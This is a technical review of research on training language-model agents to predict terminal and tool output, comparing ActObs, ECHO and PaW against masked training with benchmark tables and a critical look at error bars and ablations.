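Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, introduced ActObs, which removes the mask from tool output during fine-tuning. With $\mathcal A$ for the positions of tokens the agent wrote and $\mathcal O$ for the positions of terminal output, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_\lambda(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid z_{<i})+\lambda\sum_{i\in\mathcal O}\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid z_{<i})}{|\mathcal A|+\lambda|\mathcal O|}.$$

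Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary action-only training, and ActObs uses $\lambda=1$. Both mask the prompt.

They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. They then trained every model with the same GRPO procedure for 135 steps on 2,392 other terminal tasks, with the output masked as usual. A third version, the observation-first control, spent one epoch learning only the output and a second learning only the actions.

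The table gives percentages for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The ranges are one standard error.

| Model and stage | Pass@1, action-only | Pass@1, ActObs | Pass@1, observation-first | Pass@16, action-only | Pass@16, ActObs | Pass@16, observation-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fine-tuned | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 16.9 ± 1.2 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 |
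| 4B, after GRPO | 5.6 ± 0.4 | 7.2 ± 0.4 | 5.3 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 19.1 ± 1.4 | 16.9 ± 1.0 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 9.2 ± 0.5 | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 8.3 ± 0.5 | 24.7 ± 1.2 | 22.5 ± 1.2 | 24.7 ± 1.6 |
| 8B, after GRPO | 12.3 ± 0.5 | 11.0 ± 0.5 | 11.9 ± 0.5 | 23.6 ± 1.2 | 27.0 ± 1.3 | 23.6 ± 1.0 |

The scores were similar after fine-tuning and diverged after GRPO, but in different ways at the two model sizes. At 4B, ActObs gained more than action-only training on single attempts. At 8B, it trailed action-only training by 1.3 points on pass@1 both before and after GRPO. Its advantage appeared only over many attempts, with GRPO raising its pass@16 by 4.5 points and lowering the action-only model's by 1.1.

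The 4B gap in pass@1 looks firmest, at nearly three times its standard error. The 8B gaps in pass@1 and pass@16 are each a little under twice their standard errors. The 4B gap in pass@16 is only one task, with 17 solved against 16.

Even these figures understate the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues calculated the errors by resampling the recorded attempts at each task. A task that failed 16 times fails in every resample, so the calculation leaves out the chance that further attempts would solve it. It also leaves out variation from training runs and from the choice of tasks. At 8B, ActObs solved 24 tasks and the action-only model solved 21. Only ActObs solved five of these tasks, and only the action-only model solved two. If each of those seven tasks was equally likely to go to either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time.

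A test on 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages gives stronger support for training on tool output. The 4B ActObs model was slightly behind the action-only model before GRPO, at 1.0% pass@1 against 1.4%. After GRPO it was ahead, at 13.9% against 9.7%, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.6. At 8B the lead was 1.5 points, not much more than its standard error.

### Timing and matching

The observation-first control learned from the same terminal output as ActObs and had twice as much training in total, but after GRPO it did only about as well as the action-only model. Training on the output at some point is evidently not enough. A related run trained on actions and output together for the first 100 steps of fine-tuning, then on actions alone. At 8B, its pass@8 after GRPO was 19.1%, below both ActObs (23.6%) and action-only training (21.0%). Perhaps the later action-only training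 erased what the model had learned about the terminal. Testing this would require measuring how well each model could still predict output when GRPO began, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

To test whether the output has to match the command, they trained a model on actions paired with output from other sessions. After fine-tuning, this shuffled-observation model scored 3.7% on pass@1 at 8B, less than half of ActObs's 7.9%. But a model trained with unrelated server logs in place of the terminal output also scored 7.9%. Wrong output that looks right seems to do more harm than obviously irrelevant output.

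The shuffled output was probably in both the context and the loss. If so, the model also practised choosing its next command after reading the output of a different command, which could harm it even without any prediction loss. The model trained on shuffled output repeated the same command after 76% of errors, compared with 52% for ActObs. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues didn't train either control with GRPO. ActObs's advantage appears only after GRPO, so these controls can't show whether that advantage depends on matching commands to their results.

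### What action-only training does to prediction

Action-only fine-tuning made the models worse at predicting terminal output. Zhang and colleagues measured this on 300 sessions outside the training set, giving each model the real text up to each output token and recording the probability it assigned to that token. ActObs improved on the base model. Part of the improvement came from a fixed header that opens every output, but ActObs also did better on error messages, shell prompts and other text after the header.

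This decline can happen even though the action-only model reads terminal output throughout training, because its loss only trains it to use output it has already received, not to predict that output from the command. Chatterjee and colleagues found a similar effect with instructions: training on responses alone lowered the probability that models assigned to them.

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline by comparing two gradients at each saved checkpoint, one for predicting actions and one for predicting output. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, started at 0.83, so a step that improved the action predictions would also have improved the output predictions. The similarity fell to about zero within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps and stayed there. Under action-only training, the output gradient grew to about 41 times the size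 of the action gradient because the model had fitted the actions and not the output, whereas under ActObs it stayed at about half the size of the action gradient.

The measurements explain why action-only training stopped improving the predictions, but not why it made them worse. If two gradients are unrelated, then to a first approximation a small step along one leaves the other loss unchanged. The predictions must have gotten worse because of effects that this approximation misses, such as many small conflicts between the gradients that are too weak to show up in the cosine.

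It is also unclear whether the lost predictions caused the weaker results after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that entropy links the two. After GRPO at 8B, the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions was 0.779 for ActObs and 0.716 for action-only training. Most of the difference came late in commands, where the model chooses arguments, flags and file paths. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more memory than the default. The successful ActObs run tried a dozen variants of the launch command, changing one setting at a time, until the machine had enough memory.

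Higher entropy can't be the whole explanation. When the action-only model's sampling temperature was raised until its entropy matched that of ActObs, its scores changed by at most 0.7 points and it solved no new tasks. The shuffled-observation model also had raised entropy after fine-tuning, but it performed badly.

Another possibility is that ActObs learned to imitate the recorded actions less closely. Tool output makes up 45% of the tokens, so setting $\lambda=1$ cuts each action token's share of the loss to 55% of its value at $\lambda=0$. A second epoch of action-only training made the model slightly more certain of its commands, whereas ActObs made it less certain. Action-only training with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, followed by GRPO, would show whether weaker imitation brings some of the same benefit. The results at intermediate weights fit either explanation. As $\lambda$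 rose from 0 through 0.05 and 0.25 to 1, pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.0%.

### Predicting output during reinforcement learning

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add the prediction loss during reinforcement learning instead. The agent's own tokens keep the GRPO loss, and terminal output from the same rollouts gets

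$$\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{Env}}=-\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal O|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal O'}\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal O$ is everything the environment returned and $\mathcal O'$ is the part that the model learns to predict. The model has already computed these probabilities for the GRPO update, so the extra loss costs almost nothing. In their 8B runs, often fewer than 15% of rollouts solved the task, which left a great deal of terminal output from failures that GRPO could hardly use.

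The targets leave out the standard warnings that the surrounding program adds when it can't parse a command. The model memorised these warnings within about 60 steps and then had little left to learn from them. The loss on real terminal output levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 nats per token, so the model gave a typical token a probability of 90–95%.

The weight on the prediction loss has to be small. Of the seven values Shrivastava and colleagues tried, those from 0.01 to 0.05 helped. Lower ones had no reliable effect, performance stalled or fell at 0.1, and at 0.2 training could collapse into rollouts whose output was easy to predict but useless. The prediction loss probably disrupted the parameters that produce commands, and broken commands tend to return the same few errors. The loss doesn't reward the agent for choosing commands with predictable results, because it takes the commands as given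 and no gradient flows through the choice of command.

ActObs works with a weight of 1, which is consistent with this because its action loss pushes every token towards a known good answer. In GRPO, positive and negative advantages largely cancel, so a much smaller prediction loss can overwhelm the signal. Fine-tuning also uses fixed recordings, so a worsening model can't add its own errors to the training data.

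The table compares GRPO with and without the prediction loss after 500 steps. The second starting model is Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on about 15,000 expert sessions. "Similar tasks" are 100 held-out tasks of the kind used in training.

| Starting model | Similar tasks, GRPO | Similar tasks, ECHO | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GRPO | Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
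| Qwen3-8B, expert fine-tuning | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

The gains on similar tasks are large and consistent. Shrivastava and colleagues emphasise that the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 doubled for two of the models. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the 8B model went from 12 successes to 23, the 14B model from 23 to 48, and the fine-tuned model from 34 to 35. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so only the 14B gain clearly exceeds the noise. For the fine-tuned model, pass@3 fell from 14.38 to 13.82, and pass@5 didn't change.

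Zhang and colleagues also got mixed results when they ran ECHO on models they had fine-tuned on terminal sessions. Starting from the 8B action-only model, ECHO scored 9.6% on pass@1 and 25.8% on pass@16, compared with 12.3% and 23.6% for plain GRPO. So on harder tasks, predicting output seems to help most when the model hasn't already trained on terminal sessions. The weight may matter too. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05. The main text of *ECHO* gives that value for every run, but its appendix lists 0.02 for the fine-tuned model.

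ECHO also made the models much better at predicting tool output in sessions recorded from a stronger model. For Qwen3-8B on the similar tasks, the loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token, while GRPO alone barely changed it.

The most direct evidence that prediction affects action comes from runs with no reward. Shrivastava and colleagues trained their best 8B model for 100 more steps on the prediction loss alone, and it improved by 3.8 points on the similar tasks. When they kept only rollouts in which every tool call was valid, it improved by 10.0 points on a set of Python scripting tasks and by 5.2 on another terminal set, but lost 3.9 on a third. They report the best checkpoint for each, which inflates the gains. Still, no action was a target in these runs, so any real gain must have come through the shared weights.

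### A loss that gives up on unpredictable text

Some tool output can't be predicted by any agent. A shopping site's search results contain product codes such as B07DKGJR74, and ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$, pushes hardest on exactly these tokens. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, propose a different loss. (They are not the group behind SKILL0.) Their method, PaW, gives an observation token with probability $p$ the loss

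$$\ell(p)=\begin{cases}1-p & \text{if } p\le 0.2,\\ 0 & \text{if } p>0.2.\end{cases}$$

The push on a token's raw score is $1-p$ under cross-entropy and $p(1-p)$ under the new loss. For a product code with $p=0.001$, the push is 0.999 under cross-entropy and about 0.001 under the new loss. The new loss's push peaks at 0.16, when $p=0.2$, and above that probability the token counts as learned.

PaW applies this loss to the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain of its action. It multiplies the loss by one minus the ratio of the group's average reward to the maximum reward, so the loss has more weight on tasks that the agent fails. The table gives success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged over three training runs.

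| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| PaW | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| PaW with a constant weight of 1 | 75.5 | 67.0 |
| PaW with cross-entropy | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| PaW with shuffled observations | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| PaW with random tokens as targets | 69.8 | 60.8 |

PaW raised scores by about 8 points on each benchmark, while a 7B model gained 3.0 and 4.0 points. On WebShop, a 1.7B Qwen3 model gained 8.8 points and a 14B Qwen2.5 model gained 2.4. The largest gain was also on WebShop, where a 3B Llama model rose from 4.0% under GRPO to 62.2%. Predicting tool output seems to have kept that model learning until it found its first successes.

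With cross-entropy in place of the clipped loss, the model did worse than plain GRPO. Lu and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy overfits noise, but it may have failed only because its weight was too high. The weight starts near 1 when the agent rarely succeeds and is still about 0.3 when it succeeds 70% of the time. ECHO used cross-entropy with a weight of 0.05 and could collapse at 0.2. The weights aren't strictly comparable, because the two methods average their losses differently. Lu and colleagues don't report a run with a smaller weight.

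The shuffled run is a better control than the one in ActObs because it includes reinforcement learning. The observation also comes after the action in each training sequence, so a wrong observation can't affect how the model learns to act at that step. Shuffling removed most of the benefit on ALFWorld and nearly all of it on WebShop. For this method, at least, most of the gain comes from learning what an action does.

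In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. They trained a 7B model to write out its prediction of the next observation, using GRPO to reward predictions that resembled the real one. The model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 11.5% to 37.3%. It still rose to 34.6% when they compared the predictions with observations from other steps, and to 30.4% when a coin flip decided the reward.

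The two studies differ in their baselines as well as their losses. Che and colleagues started from an untrained agent that failed to execute a valid action at 63% of its steps, and all three kinds of training reduced this to 20% or less. Lu and colleagues compared PaW with an agent that GRPO had already trained on the task, which would have learned to execute valid actions anyway. Che and colleagues' result shows that a gain over an untrained model may not come from better prediction, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between PaW and its shuffled version.

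### Why search training seems to disagree

In Search-R1, masking retrieved passages raised a 7B model's average score by 8.8 points. But training models to predict tool output helped in ActObs, ECHO and PaW. These experiments overlap little, as the table shows.

| Loss on the output | Terminal, household or shopping output | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Policy loss with the rollout's advantage | no result | much worse than masking (Search-R1) |
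| Cross-entropy prediction | better in most ActObs and ECHO comparisons; worse in PaW's ablation | mixed reports |
| Clipped prediction | 2.4 to 8.8 points better under GRPO for Qwen models, 58 for a Llama model (PaW) | about 1 point better under GRPO (PaW) |

The simplest explanation is that Search-R1 without its mask used the policy loss, which penalises accurate passages in failed rollouts. PaW never penalises these passages, and it raised GRPO's average on the same seven question sets from 43.9 to 44.8 for a 3B model and from 47.9 to 48.8 for a 7B model. Training on passages therefore doesn't have to hurt a search agent.

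The weight given to tool output in the loss could explain the difference equally well. Search-R1 without its mask gives a passage token the same weight as one the agent wrote, while ECHO gives output a twentieth of full weight and PaW limits how strongly each token can affect the update. A prediction loss at full weight might have hurt Search-R1 just as much, and a policy loss at a twentieth of that weight might have done little harm. Separating the two explanations would require training the same search agent with each loss at several weights.

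The kind of output probably matters as well. A command largely determines what the terminal prints, so a model that learns to predict the output also learns what the command does. A search query determines much less about the wording of an encyclopedia article, which would explain why PaW's gains were smaller for search than for household tasks and shopping, although the search agents also had at most four turns to use what they had learned.

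Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, report that ECHO's loss was unstable on search questions and WebShop, and that agents trained with it sometimes did worse than agents trained with plain reinforcement learning. They attribute this to irrelevant text in the observations. Their method splits each observation into sentences or page elements and scores each part by how probable the agent's actual next response is when that part replaces the whole observation. Only the highest-scoring parts become training targets, but the agent still reads the whole observation. Because the score measures what the agent used, the method can select the wrong sentence when the agent misreads an observation.

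Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, replacing the observation with a target written around what the agent needs to know for its decision. They too report that this teaches more than predicting the next observation. The case for selection is weaker for terminal output. When Zhang and colleagues removed repeated lines and other routine text from the targets, the 8B model scored 7.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 7.9% for the full output, a difference within the error. They didn't continue that run with GRPO.

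All of these agents had their tools during testing. A model that has learned to predict what a command will print might need to run fewer commands, or cope better when it can't run any. As with Search-R1, testing the masked and unmasked versions without their tools would show whether learning to predict tool output helps the agent work without tools.
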